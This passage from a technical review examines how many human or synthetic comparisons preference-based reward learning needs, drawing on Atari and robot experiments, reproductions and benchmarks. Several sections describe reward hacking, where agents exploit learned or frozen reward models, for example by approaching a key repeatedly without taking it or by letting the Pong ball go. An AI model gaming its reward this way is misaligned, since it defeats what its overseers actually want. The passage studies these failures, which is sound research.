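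In Enduro, demonstrations from a mediocre expert held the agent back. The tester who recorded them averaged 641 points. An agent without demonstrations reached 1,600, while one with demonstrations and automatic labels reached only 1,200. Training keeps the recordings permanently in DQN's store of experience and pushes the agent to value the expert's action above any other, even when the reward model predicts more reward for a better one. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah found it surprising that demonstrations took priority over comparisons, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing. When the researchers tried phasing out the push toward the expert's actions, results improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

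A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, worried that synthetic labels merely help an agent reconstruct the game's own reward. In that case, the reviewer argued, the proper comparison is with an agent that has demonstrations and the true reward. The paper's appendix contains one:

| Game | Demonstrations and 6,800 labels | Demonstrations and true reward | Expert's average |
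|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The agents in the first column also had the 1,000 automatic labels. They scored lower than the true-reward agents on seven of the nine games, often by a third or more. Ibarz and colleagues call the comparison unfair because the true-reward agent received feedback on every step and theirs on less than 1% of steps. That is a good reason not to call the method a failure, but the table still shows how much performance is lost when a few thousand comparisons replace a known reward. The Seaquest result overstates the loss, since the agent failed to surface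 largely because game endings had been removed.

The same reviewer asked whether labelers' time would be better spent recording more demonstrations. Half the recordings worked as well as all of them, which suggests it would not, at least for recordings by the same expert. The researchers didn't directly compare the two uses of labelers' time.

Ranking whole games reduces the number of comparisons much further. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) describes T-REX, a method that learns a reward from 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best. Ranking 12 games requires at most 66 pairwise comparisons. T-REX scored higher than the 2018 agents on three of the seven games that both papers cover: 221 on Breakout, 32,346 on Q\*bert and 747 on Seaquest. It did worse on the other four, including Hero, where it scored zero.

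However, the 66 comparisons aren't equivalent to 66 of the 2018 labels, because each one covers two entire games, and the program cut the ranked games into thousands of pairs of shorter stretches for training. The recordings also came from agents at different stages of training on the true reward, so making them required a reward that already worked. The 2019 comparison mistakenly gives the 2018 budget as 3,400 labels, but the scores it lists come from the runs with 6,800.

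### Human labels helped on one game and hurt on three

With the same demonstrations and the same number of labels, human labels led to better play than synthetic ones only on BeamRider. Human labels did clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well on most of the other games. Ibarz and colleagues think the BeamRider contractors probably shaped the reward helpfully without meaning to. On the three games where human labels did badly, they found that the contractors had taught a different goal from the one the game's score measures.

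In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent could exploit this preference by letting the ball go, which sometimes earned more predicted reward because the restart offered an easy hit. Synthetic labels were enough to solve Pong at every label budget, whereas the agent trained on human labels improved significantly when the number of labels doubled from 3,400 to 6,800.

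The short clips may have encouraged this preference. Most of a Pong rally passes without a point, so a 1.7-second clip often shows only the ball going back and forth. The program records a tie, but a person can see that one player hit the ball and the other did nothing. Choosing the hit seems sensible, and thousands of such choices produce a reward for hitting the ball.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, and the agent learned to be passive. The game's score doesn't penalize dying, and a player has to take risks to reach anything valuable.

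The instructions may have contributed to some of this. Ibarz and colleagues write that they instructed contractors as in 2017, to judge only what the clips show. If the contractors received the full 2017 guide, it told them that a clip showing a death is "definitely bad", and its line on Breakout began with hitting the ball with the paddle. In those two games the contractors would have been following the guide. But the line on Pong was about knocking the ball past the opponent, so the contractors' emphasis on hitting in that game was their own.

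The researchers had expected people to be most useful in games that are hard to explore, where a labeler can reward a promising direction before the agent has earned any points. The contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, but their answers created what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the agent repeated a fruitless behavior because it kept earning predicted reward. In 2017, human labels had succeeded on Enduro because they rewarded progress. Driving toward other cars leads to passing them almost automatically, but walking toward a door in Montezuma's Revenge is useless unless the agent also goes through it.

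People also labeled new clips less often than the program did, about every 1.2 million agent steps instead of every 100,000. An agent that had found a way to earn reward without playing well could therefore continue for about twelve times as long before human labels began to correct it. The researchers report no synthetic run with the same delay, so some of the gap between human and synthetic labels may come from timing rather than judgment.

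### Labeling mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates between 5% and 10% in the human labels, or 340 to 680 wrong labels in a budget of 6,800. The reward model allows for an error rate of 5%, the bottom of that range.

To test how much such mistakes matter, the researchers made the program give wrong answers at several error rates, then compared the scores of agents trained with demonstrations and 6,800 synthetic labels. Errors at the human rate had only a minor effect on most games but seriously lowered scores on Montezuma's Revenge. So many pairs in that game are ties that informative labels are scarce, which may be why errors do more harm there.

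This experiment separates two explanations that the 2017 paper had not distinguished. Random errors at the human rate barely affected results on Pong and Breakout, so they can't explain why human labels did so much worse in those games. The contractors' preference for hitting the ball is the better explanation. On Montezuma's Revenge, both random errors and the penalty for dying contributed to the worse results.

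The test is limited because the program's errors were random, and people's errors usually aren't. People are most likely to make mistakes on pairs that are confusing or nearly equal, and several labelers may make the same one. The researchers also don't explain how they decided which answers were mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game score as a mistake, some of the 5 to 10% were deliberate choices, such as preferring a hit in Pong.

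The error rate also depends on who labels and what they judge. In the T-REX experiments, crowd workers watched pairs of recorded games and chose the better one. The most common of six answers for each pair matched the true ranking only 59% of the time on Enduro and 88% on Breakout, with the other games in between. Using the crowd's labels instead of the correct ranking lowered the Enduro score from 587 to almost zero. Checking a sample of labels first would show whether a budget can assume 5 to 10% errors.

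### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

By the end of a successful run, a reward model has learned from 6,800 labels covering the agent's play from its clumsy early games to its best ones. To test whether other agents could learn from such a model without more labeling, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run for each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

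The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, and it did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agent did what researchers call reward hacking. It found behavior that the reward model scored too highly, so the predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed.

Imprecise timing causes some of these loopholes. The reward model learns from totals over 25 steps, so it can place a reward slightly before or after the event it is meant to reward. If it assigns the reward for picking up a key to the steps just before the character touches the key, an agent could repeatedly approach the key and back away, earning the reward each time without picking it up.

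Another source is that comparisons show which of two clips is better but not by how much. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat one worth 10, and both comparisons produce the same label. The reward model can learn that 100 is much better than 11 only from other pairs that connect them. If it underrates a large, rare reward, the agent may collect small ones instead.

When labeling continues during training, the people or program providing the labels soon receive clips of the new trick and rate them lower. The researchers observed temporary drops in score while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) cite these failures as a reason to keep collecting feedback throughout the agent's training.

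The 2017 experiments had already shown that a reward model trained only on early play works badly, and the obvious remedy was to add labels from later play. The frozen reward models of 2018 were also trained on labels from later play, yet they still failed on three games. Each model's labels came from one agent's path through the game, and a new agent that starts from different random numbers may reach situations that the first one never did.

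A team that wants to train a second agent should therefore plan to collect more labels, even if it already has a good reward model. The 2018 experiments don't show how many. The researchers compared a frozen model with a full new round of training, but didn't try starting from the finished model and adding a few hundred new comparisons.

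## Matthew Rahtz's independent reproduction

Three of the researchers behind the 2018 follow-up had also worked on the original experiments, so it wasn't an independent check. Matthew Rahtz, who was not an author of either paper, rebuilt the method from the published description as a side project. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes the work, including the bugs and failed runs. His reproduction covers only a small part of the 2017 results.

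### Three tasks

| Task | Labels | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Move a dot to the middle of a square | Synthetic | 150,000 time steps, about an hour |
| Pong | Synthetic | 20 million time steps, about 13 hours |
| Enduro, keeping level with other cars | Rahtz's own | About 2.5 hours, including labeling |

Rahtz got all three tasks to work. The moving dot was a toy task invented to test the code. Rahtz doesn't report how many synthetic labels were used for the moving dot or Pong. These two results show that an outsider can build a working version of the training loop from the paper, but they don't test the amounts of feedback used in 2017.

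Rahtz didn't attempt the eight robots, the backflip, or the other five Atari games. The only task with human labels was level driving, which has no standard score, so the evidence of success is again a video. The reproduction therefore doesn't test the best-known figures, 700 human comparisons per robot and 5,500 per game.

### About 1,000 comparisons for level driving

For Enduro, Rahtz first spent about an hour comparing 500 pairs of clips of random driving, or 7.2 seconds per pair. The reward model trained on those comparisons for half an hour. The agent then trained for an hour while Rahtz continued labeling.

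Rahtz doesn't give the final number of labels, but another hour at the same pace would have added 500, for a total of about 1,000 comparisons in two hours. That is similar to the roughly 1,300 that Christiano and colleagues used for the same behavior.

However, Rahtz used an easier version of the game, with a time limit that ended each race before the weather changed, because changes in the background had confused the original agent. The reproduction confirms that roughly a thousand comparisons can teach an agent to drive level with other cars in constant scenery, but not that the original agent could have learned from fewer than 1,300.

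Rahtz's pace is close to what Kazantzidis and colleagues measured and slower than the 3 to 5 seconds reported for the 2017 contractors. At 7.2 seconds each, 1,300 comparisons would take 2.6 hours. A second window played the agent's latest full episode, so Rahtz could see how the driving was changing overall while judging short clips. The 2017 paper doesn't mention its labelers having this help.

### Parts of the method that Rahtz left out

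The documentation of a 2020 rewrite of Rahtz's code lists where the reproduction departed from the paper:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Rahtz |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Clips shown | Pairs the models disagree on | Random pairs |
| Label rate | Falls during training | Constant |
| Safeguards against memorizing labels | Dropout, batch normalization and a penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) | Dropout |
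| Labeler mistakes | Assumes 10% of answers are random | No allowance |

None of these parts is necessary for Pong or for driving level with other cars in constant scenery, but that is weak evidence that they are useless. Pong is the easiest of the 2017 games to learn from labels, and Rahtz's program could generate unlimited synthetic labels. Reducing the label rate during training helps make good use of a limited number of labels, so leaving it out wouldn't matter much when labels are unlimited. The evidence for choosing clips at random is stronger, since training seemed to succeed more often that way in Rahtz's early experiments. Rahtz reports no such comparison for the other parts, so they might still reduce the number of labels needed or the number of failed runs.

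Rahtz left out the allowance for mistakes for a different reason, having found no way to implement it that would affect the gradients, the signals that tell a network how to change. But it does affect them. Let P be the probability that the plain formula gives to the clip the labeler chose. The strength with which that answer pushes the two predicted sums apart is

- without the allowance: 1 − P
- with the allowance: 0.9 × P × (1 − P) / (0.9 × P + 0.05)

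For an ordinary answer with P = 0.73, the push is 0.27 without the allowance and 0.25 with it, so the allowance makes little difference. If the predicted sums are 10 and 0 and the labeler picks the second clip by mistake, P is about 0.000045. The push is then almost 1 without the allowance and about 0.0008 with it, so the allowance reduces the mistake's influence by a factor of around 1,200.

The synthetic labels for Pong contained no mistakes, so that run couldn't have benefited from the allowance for labeling errors. Rahtz probably made a few errors on Enduro, but the agent still learned. A careful labeler who built the system is likely to make fewer errors than a contractor several hours into a shift.

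### Settings that worked one time in three

Near the end of the project, Rahtz had trouble getting even the moving dot to train. Rahtz started three more copies of a run that had succeeded, and only one of the copies worked.

Three repeats are too few to estimate a success rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. But the result shows that the same settings can succeed in one run and still fail often, even on a trivial task with error-free labels. Every human-label result in the 2017 paper comes from a single run. Rahtz doesn't report a success rate for Pong or Enduro either.

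Failed runs also add to the number of labels a project needs, so the number used in one successful run is always a lower limit. The clips come from the agent's own behavior, so a new attempt needs at least some new comparisons. If level driving succeeded one time in three (a rate chosen only for illustration) and every attempt needed a full set of 1,000 labels, a team would use 3,000 on average for each working agent.

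The following year, Rahtz and three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley got the same success rate on a harder task with human labels. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) used the 2017 method as a baseline on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. Each run used 15 minutes of human labeling. One of three runs learned to land, and the other two only learned to hover.

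Rahtz and colleagues explain that in the failed runs the agent never produced clips that would let a person give informative answers. For example, a person can't choose a clip of a landing if no clip shows one. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this exploration problem with demonstrations.

The Lunar Lander result is consistent with the 2017 label counts. Fifteen minutes allows 125 comparisons at Rahtz's Enduro pace and at most 300 at the contractors' fastest pace, while the 2017 experiments with human feedback used at least 700. The paper's own method landed in over 90% of episodes after 15 minutes of demonstrations, but the person had first spent about an hour teaching the agent simpler skills, such as descending steadily. With an extra hour of comparisons, the baseline might have succeeded too.

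### Bugs that the reward model's accuracy didn't reveal

After Rahtz finished the basic program, training failed for a couple of months because of errors in normalization, which means putting numbers on a standard scale. Rahtz had forgotten to normalize the screen images used to train the reward model, and the program also scaled the predicted rewards incorrectly.

The reward model predicted the preferred clip with good accuracy, so the usual check didn't reveal the problem. Accuracy only measures how often the preferred clip gets the higher total reward. Multiplying every predicted reward by 100, or adding the same amount to every step, doesn't change which clip has the higher total. But the policy trains on the rewards themselves, and a badly scaled reward can stop it from learning.

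Rahtz found the bug after noticing that the reward model worked much better when its input was the difference between successive frames, which seemed strange for such a simple task. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the unchanging background, and this led him to a problem with how the program scaled the images.

A second bug is more troubling for anyone who wants to repeat the experiments. The reward model processes the two clips of a comparison with two copies of the same network. Dropout should switch off the same random units in both copies so that both clips get the same treatment, but Rahtz's program switched off different ones. When Rahtz corrected this, training stopped working, although the accuracy looked exactly the same.

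Rahtz doesn't explain why the incorrect version worked better. Christiano and colleagues specify a dropout setting of 0.5 for Atari, but not whether both clips share the same pattern of dropped units. A team using 5,500 labels could therefore follow the paper exactly and still fail because of a choice the paper leaves out, rather than because of the number of labels.

### Eight months and $850

Rahtz planned to spend three months on the reproduction but needed eight, working part-time. He spent most of that time debugging. Getting the program to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing it.

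Rahtz spent about $850 on rented computers, not counting his own time or 1,500 hours of computing on a university cluster. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated $25 of computing for one Atari run of a system that already worked, so Rahtz's bill would have paid for 34 such runs. Two hours of labeling for Enduro would cost $14.50 at the US minimum wage. For a newcomer in 2018, labels were a minor expense compared with the work of getting the method to function.

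### Did the Enduro reward model only memorize?

Rahtz suspected that the Enduro labels covered nearly every position the other cars could take on the track. If so, the reward model may have succeeded by memorizing examples, without learning a rule that applies to new situations.

This is plausible because driving level with other cars depends mainly on where the nearest cars are, and 1,000 comparisons show up to 2,000 clips. Stopping the race before the weather changed also made the screens more alike, so a new screen would usually resemble one Rahtz had already judged.

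Memorizing would do no harm in this one task, but it would affect how many labels other tasks need. A reward model that memorizes needs labels for every kind of situation, so a number sufficient for Enduro would be far too small for a game with many different screens. If the model learns a general rule, such as "stay beside the nearest car", the number of labels needed could grow much more slowly as situations multiply.

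Rahtz proposed a test that would replace the neural network with a simpler program. The program would use the answers to rank all the labeled clips from worst to best, then reward new behavior according to the rank of the most similar clip. If an agent trained this way drove just as well, the task wouldn't need a network's ability to generalize. Rahtz didn't run the test, so whether Enduro needs that ability remains open. If the reward model caused the original agent's confusion when the background changed, that confusion would be consistent with memorization.

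In Pong, Rahtz noticed that the predicted reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball, even though the synthetic labels depended only on points. This does look like learning beyond the labels, and it is the kind of reward shaping that Christiano and colleagues suggested as an explanation when synthetic labels beat the true reward on the robots. But Rahtz only observed it on a graph and didn't measure whether it helped the agent learn.

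### Public code and the results people got from it

OpenAI published its own implementation, *rl-teacher*, in August 2017. It consists of a reward model, example agents and a web page for labeling. Excluding the agents, it has fewer than 1,000 lines of code. OpenAI asked researchers to send in their results but reported none in the announcement.

The documentation adds little evidence about how many labels are needed. On a short version of Hopper, it compares one run trained with 1,400 synthetic labels to training on the true reward, and shows the learning curves without a table of scores. It also has videos of robots that learned tricks from human feedback, including a Walker that dances ballet and a Cheetah that tap-dances. It gives no label counts for these tricks and describes all the videos as "cherry-picked".

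The most informative results probably obtained with this code come from Cao and colleagues, who tested the 2017 method as a baseline on five robots. The description of their published code, *RLHPS*, copies whole sentences from *rl-teacher*, including the one about ballet. With 1,400 labels, the baseline outscored training on the true reward by roughly 500 points on Walker and about matched it on Hopper. On Cheetah, both scored between 3,000 and 3,500. Agents generally did better with 1,400 labels than with 700.

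These scores, obtained with a different learning algorithm (PPO), support the 2017 finding that about a thousand synthetic labels can replace the true reward on simple robots. They aren't evidence about people, because the program Cao and colleagues describe computes each preference from the reward, although they often write of "human" inputs.

In 2020, Cody Wild at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI rewrote Rahtz's code so that researchers could use it with any task with images and any learning algorithm. The documentation reports no new training results and repeats that the simplified method was enough for the tasks Rahtz had tried, so the rewrite doesn't count as a second reproduction.

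*DIY RLHF* describes a later version that the software company AE Studio built from scratch so that one person could do the labeling and training. Its agent learned to balance a pole on a cart after two rounds of labeling and training, which took less than 30 minutes in total. On Pong, the agent learned to return balls in the bottom half of the screen but lost every point in the top half. AE Studio thought more training would have fixed this but stopped there, and it did not publish the number of labels.

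## Later benchmark versions of the 2017 method

Most researchers who test the 2017 method today rebuild it around PPO, a newer algorithm that, like TRPO, limits how far each update can change the policy. They call the result PrefPPO and use it as a baseline for new methods. These versions add runs that the 2017 experiments lacked, but nearly all their labels are synthetic. PrefPPO also differs from the original in more than its learning algorithm.

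### What PrefPPO changes

*B-Pref* contains one of the best-documented versions. It differs from the 2017 robot experiments as follows:

| | 2017 robots | PrefPPO in *B-Pref* |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | TRPO | PPO |
| Tasks | Eight simulated robots | Two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks |
| First clips | Random behavior | Behavior of an agent trained to explore |
| Label schedule | Many early, fewer later | Equal batches until the budget runs out |
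| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | Three layers of 256 units |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 (Swimmer 0.001) | None |
| Allowance for labeling mistakes | 10% random answers | None |
| Runs per result | Five synthetic, one human | Ten synthetic |

Before asking for any labels, the program trains the agent for 32,000 steps to explore. The agent earns more reward the further its current state is from similar states it has already visited, so the first clips show more varied movement than random behavior would. The researchers gave every method in their comparison this head start. A PrefPPO score may therefore be higher than the plain 2017 method would reach with the same labels.

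The label schedule could have the opposite effect. On the walking robots, PrefPPO received 100 or 200 labels every 32,000 steps, up to a total of 1,000 or 2,000. Either budget runs out after ten batches, or about 320,000 steps, and the reward model then stops improving. At that point in a 10-million-frame run, the 2017 schedule would have delivered only 218 of its 700 labels. *B-Pref* tested falling and rising label rates with another method, PEBBLE, but neither brought a big gain on most tasks.

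They also tuned the settings separately for each task. For PrefPPO on the robot-arm tasks, they chose among four intervals between batches and five batch sizes, for 20 combinations. The labels were synthetic, so this search required no human answers. Trying each combination once with people, at 10,000 labels a run, would take 200,000 answers that the final run's label budget would not include. At four seconds each, those answers would take about 220 hours.

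### PrefPPO against PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (2021), by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, still learns a reward from comparisons but trains the agent with SAC, an algorithm that stores past experience and reuses it. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. It also introduced the exploration stage that was later added to PrefPPO.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel used the 2017 method, with PPO, as a baseline and ran it ten times per condition. With 1,400 or 2,100 synthetic labels, it performed worse than PPO trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 labels, although on different robots.

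*B-Pref* repeated the comparison with these budgets for PEBBLE:

| Task | Label budgets |
|---|---|
| Walker and Quadruped (walking robots) | 500, 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Button Press and Sweep Into (robot arm) | 10,000 or 20,000 |

PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, by the widest margin with the robot arm. The benchmark presents these scores in graphs, but Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, reran both methods with the benchmark's code and published numbers. These are the results for Walker with error-free synthetic labels, as a share of the score from training on the true reward:

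| Labels | PrefPPO | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 85% |
| 500 | 95% | 74% |
| 200 | 93% | 52% |
| 100 | 68% | 34% |
| 50 | 51% | 21% |

The table doesn't show that PrefPPO walked better than PEBBLE. The percentages seem to compare each method with its own learning algorithm, which gives PEBBLE a faster baseline because SAC usually learns from much less experience than PPO. The percentages are also averages over all of training, so an agent that starts slowly gets a low figure even if it catches up.

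For Walker, these ten-run averages support the 2017 claim that training on 700 synthetic labels nearly matches training on the true reward, and they suggest that 200 might have been enough. The Cheetah results are less favorable. PrefPPO reached 62% with 500 labels and 71% with 1,000, while Christiano and colleagues reported a near match with 700. This gap doesn't refute the 2017 result, because it may come from the averaging over training or from differences between the two Cheetah tasks, but it does make it less certain that 700 labels are enough for any simple robot.

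The robot arm needed far more labels. On Sweep Into, where the arm pushes an object into a hole, PEBBLE reached 28% with 10,000 labels and 53% with 20,000. A person answering every four seconds would need 22 hours to supply 20,000 labels.

The benchmark also tested how to choose which clips to show. The 2017 and 2018 experiments found little or no benefit in choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree. *B-Pref* found that this rule clearly beat random choice with PEBBLE on Quadruped, at budgets of 1,000 and 2,000. It did better even when the labeler called many of the chosen pairs a tie. This may be because PEBBLE's exploration stage produces a wider variety of clips to choose from, but the paper didn't test this.

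Researchers still use PrefPPO as a baseline, with widely varying label budgets. Yu's *ICPL Baseline Methods* describes runs capped at 49, 150, 1,500 and 15,000 synthetic labels. Once a run reaches its cap, only the policy continues to learn. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared PrefPPO with their own method on four Quadruped tasks, and theirs did better on all four. Besides learning from comparisons, their agent learns a general representation of the robot's behavior, so this result doesn't show that the 2017 method needs more labels than its inventors reported.

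### Simulated labelers with human weaknesses

The synthetic labels of 2017 always favored the clip with more true reward. *B-Pref* added five programs that each depart from this in one way:

- **Random errors.** The program gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- **Noisy choices.** It picks the better clip with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs most often when the two clips are close.
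- **Ties.** It calls two clips equal if their totals are close. For an agent averaging 500 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip is worth about 25 points, and a difference below 2.5 counts as a tie.
- **Skipped questions.** It discards a pair if neither clip reaches that same threshold.
- **Short-sightedness.** Each step counts 10% less than the one after it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight and the first half only 7%.

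Metcalf and colleagues tested PrefPPO on Walker with all of them:

| Labels | Error-free | Ties | Skips | Short-sighted | Noisy | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 95% | 95% | 96% | 89% | 88% | 83% |
| 200 | 93% | 93% | 88% | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| 100 | 68% | 73% | 73% | 58% | 68% | 59% |
| 50 | 51% | 57% | 59% | 51% | 51% | 41% |

Random errors lowered the score most consistently, by 8 to 13% at budgets of 100 or more labels and by 20% at 50 labels. With 10% errors, PrefPPO needed 1,000 labels to do about as well as it did with 200 correct ones.

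The errors remove too little information to explain a loss that large. When both clips are equally likely to win, an answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries 1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, so 1,000 such answers carry about as much information as 530 correct ones. PEBBLE came close to this ratio, scoring 76% with 1,000 error-prone labels and 74% with 500 correct ones. The fivefold figure for PrefPPO is rough because its curve is nearly flat between 200 and 500 labels, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in labels.

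Ties and skips did little harm and sometimes helped. With 50 or 100 labels, PrefPPO scored higher when the labeler could tie or skip than it did with error-free labels. *B-Pref* reports the same result on Quadruped. An error-free program has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which teaches the reward model to separate them, and allowing ties avoids this.

The damage from labeling errors also depends on the task. On Cheetah with 500 labels, PrefPPO scored 62% with error-free labels, 63% with random errors and 72% with noisy choices. Nothing suggests that noise should help, so these differences may just reflect variation between runs.

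None of these programs combines several weaknesses, and the one that makes random errors makes them at the same rate whatever the clips show. The programs help measure how sensitive a method is to a particular kind of bad answer, but an amount of feedback that works despite 10% random errors could still fail if people misjudge the same situation every time.

### The 2020 runs with 700 and 1,400 labels

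Cao, Wong and Lin's study is closer to the 2017 experiments, since it uses five of the same robots and the same two budgets. They describe an interface where a person chooses left, right or equal, but their labels are probably synthetic, because they compute each preference from the reward. They also assume one second per answer when estimating how much time their improvements would save, instead of reporting a measured time.

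The results broadly agree with the 2017 curves. The largest relative gain over the true-reward baseline was on Swimmer, where the baseline scored about 150 and training on labels scored twice that.

That gain may be due more to PPO than to the labels. Henderson and colleagues found that a Swimmer can score about 130 by curling up and flailing, without learning to swim. If Cao and colleagues' baseline got stuck doing this, the labels only had to help the other agent escape the same behavior. Their paper mentions "10 iterations" of training without explaining whether these were ten separate runs, so it is also unclear how much chance contributed.

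The study proposed replacing left-or-right answers with a number showing how strongly the labeler prefers a clip. This raised the Swimmer score from 300 to about 350 and the Walker score by about 1,000. However, the program calculates the strength from the winning clip's reward alone, so a very good clip that barely beats another very good clip gets the strongest possible preference. The higher scores show that an agent can use more information about the true reward, but they don't show that people could supply it.

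Cao and colleagues also tried to save labels by predicting some of them from earlier ones. Replacing 420 of the 1,400 labels with predictions did not clearly hurt performance except on Cheetah. When they replaced 700, the agents did only about as well as those trained on the true reward.

They put the labeled share of training at less than 0.01%, counting each comparison as a single step. If their clips were as long as the 2017 clips, the 1,400 comparisons covered 0.14 to 0.56% of the 30 million steps. The 2017 percentages are hard to compare because of the same confusion between comparisons and steps.

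### What one, three, five or ten runs can show

The usual way to express the uncertainty of an average is a 95% confidence interval. For n runs whose scores have a standard deviation s, it extends on each side of the average by

t × s / √n

where t is a factor that grows when there are few runs, because s is then uncertain too. Suppose the standard deviation is 20% of the average score:

| Runs | t | Margin on each side |
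|---|---|---|
| 3 (2017 Atari, synthetic) | 4.30 | 50% |
| 5 (2017 robots, synthetic) | 2.78 | 25% |
| 10 (*B-Pref*) | 2.26 | 14% |

A single run gives no estimate of s, so nobody can calculate a margin for the 2017 human results from the results themselves. With three runs, only very large differences mean much. The gap between zero and 1,400 on Enduro is easily large enough, but a difference of a quarter on Seaquest or Breakout is not.

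The uncertainty in scores varies from robot to robot. Using five runs of PPO on the true reward, Henderson and colleagues estimated a score of 2,715 on Hopper, with an interval of 2,589 to 2,847, and 3,043 on Cheetah, with an interval of 1,920 to 4,165. A five-run comparison of 700 and 1,400 labels could therefore be informative on Hopper but nearly worthless on Cheetah.

More runs don't remove differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues also trained three public versions of TRPO on Cheetah, using the same settings and five runs each. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A rebuilt version of the 2017 method can therefore score much higher or lower than the original even with the same number of labels. This is a good reason to compare each version with its own true-reward baseline instead of comparing raw scores between papers.

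Single runs are more useful for estimating how often training fails outright. All eight robots trained with human labels learned their tasks. If runs failed 30% of the time, eight successes in a row would happen only 6% of the time. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with an average failure rate much above 30%, assuming the researchers published every run. A rate of 10 or 15% would fit the results and still matter to anyone paying for the labels.

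*B-Pref*, the ten-run benchmark, summarizes its scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between methods more stable, but the summary could leave out two failed runs out of ten. A team that can label only one run needs to know about such failures.

### A good agent can leave behind a poor reward model

All of these scores come from agents trained at the same time as the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) asked whether the finished reward model could train another agent from scratch, which Ibarz and colleagues had briefly tried on Atari.

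The researchers used a version of Cheetah and 2,000 synthetic comparisons, collected in 50 equal batches. A Bradley-Terry model generated the noisy labels. Every condition used the same number of comparisons, but the agent's total training varied from 1 million to 8 million steps, so it practiced for 20,000 steps between batches in the shortest condition and 160,000 in the longest. For each condition, the researchers trained ten reward models, froze them, and then trained five new agents on each.

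More practice between batches of labeled clips made the original agents better but the new agents worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that an agent that practices for longer between batches soon becomes good, so most of its clips show good running. The reward model would then learn to tell good running from slightly better running, but get few examples of the awkward earlier stages, where a new agent begins. The researchers didn't find the same effect in a simple grid world.

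The original agent avoids this problem because the reward model was learning from clips of its unskilled behavior early in training. By the end, the agent only needs guidance on behavior near its current skill level. So 2,000 comparisons can be enough to train a good agent but too few, or too badly distributed, to produce a reusable reward.

In the 2017 Atari experiments, the program discarded the oldest labels, so the final reward model no longer trained on any clips of beginner play. The Cheetah result gives a reason to doubt that this model could train a new agent from scratch, but nobody has published a test. The reward models in the 2017 robot experiments may be less affected, since a quarter of their labels came from random behavior.

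Averaging several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, may also help. In a second grid world, McKinney and colleagues rewarded an agent for staying in one of two rooms. The original agent rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes predicted high rewards there by accident. New agents trained on a single model often pursued these false rewards. New agents trained on the average of five models all did at least as well as the original, because separate models' random errors partly cancel out. The original agents performed about equally well with one model or five, so this difference could not be seen in their scores.

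Yang and colleagues found a related weakness on two Walker tasks, running and flipping. They fitted a Bradley-Terry reward to comparisons of recorded behavior, then used it to select one of the many behaviors an agent had already learned. The selected behavior performed substantially worse than one selected with the true reward. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, so they didn't separate the best moments from ordinary ones.

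A team that only needs one working agent can ignore all this and discard the reward model. If the team plans to reuse the reward model, it should freeze the model and train several new agents on it before it stops collecting labels. This training needs no further comparisons, and any failures show which situations the next batch of clips should cover.

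## Why human labels and computed labels gave different results

Most of the evidence about how many labels the 2017 method needs comes from synthetic labels, which a program computes. This evidence applies to people only if they answer comparisons much as the program does. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones on Ant and Enduro and worse on Qbert, so an estimate based on synthetic labels can be too high or too low for human labels.

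### What synthetic labels assume

Synthetic labels follow the same sum-of-rewards rule that the reward model is built to fit. Experiments with them can test whether the method recovers a reward from labels that follow this rule, but not whether human labels follow it.

Synthetic labels have no errors or delays, and they are also computed from numbers that a viewer can't see. The program compares two running robots by their exact speeds, so it picks the faster one even when the clips look identical and a person would have to guess or call it a tie.

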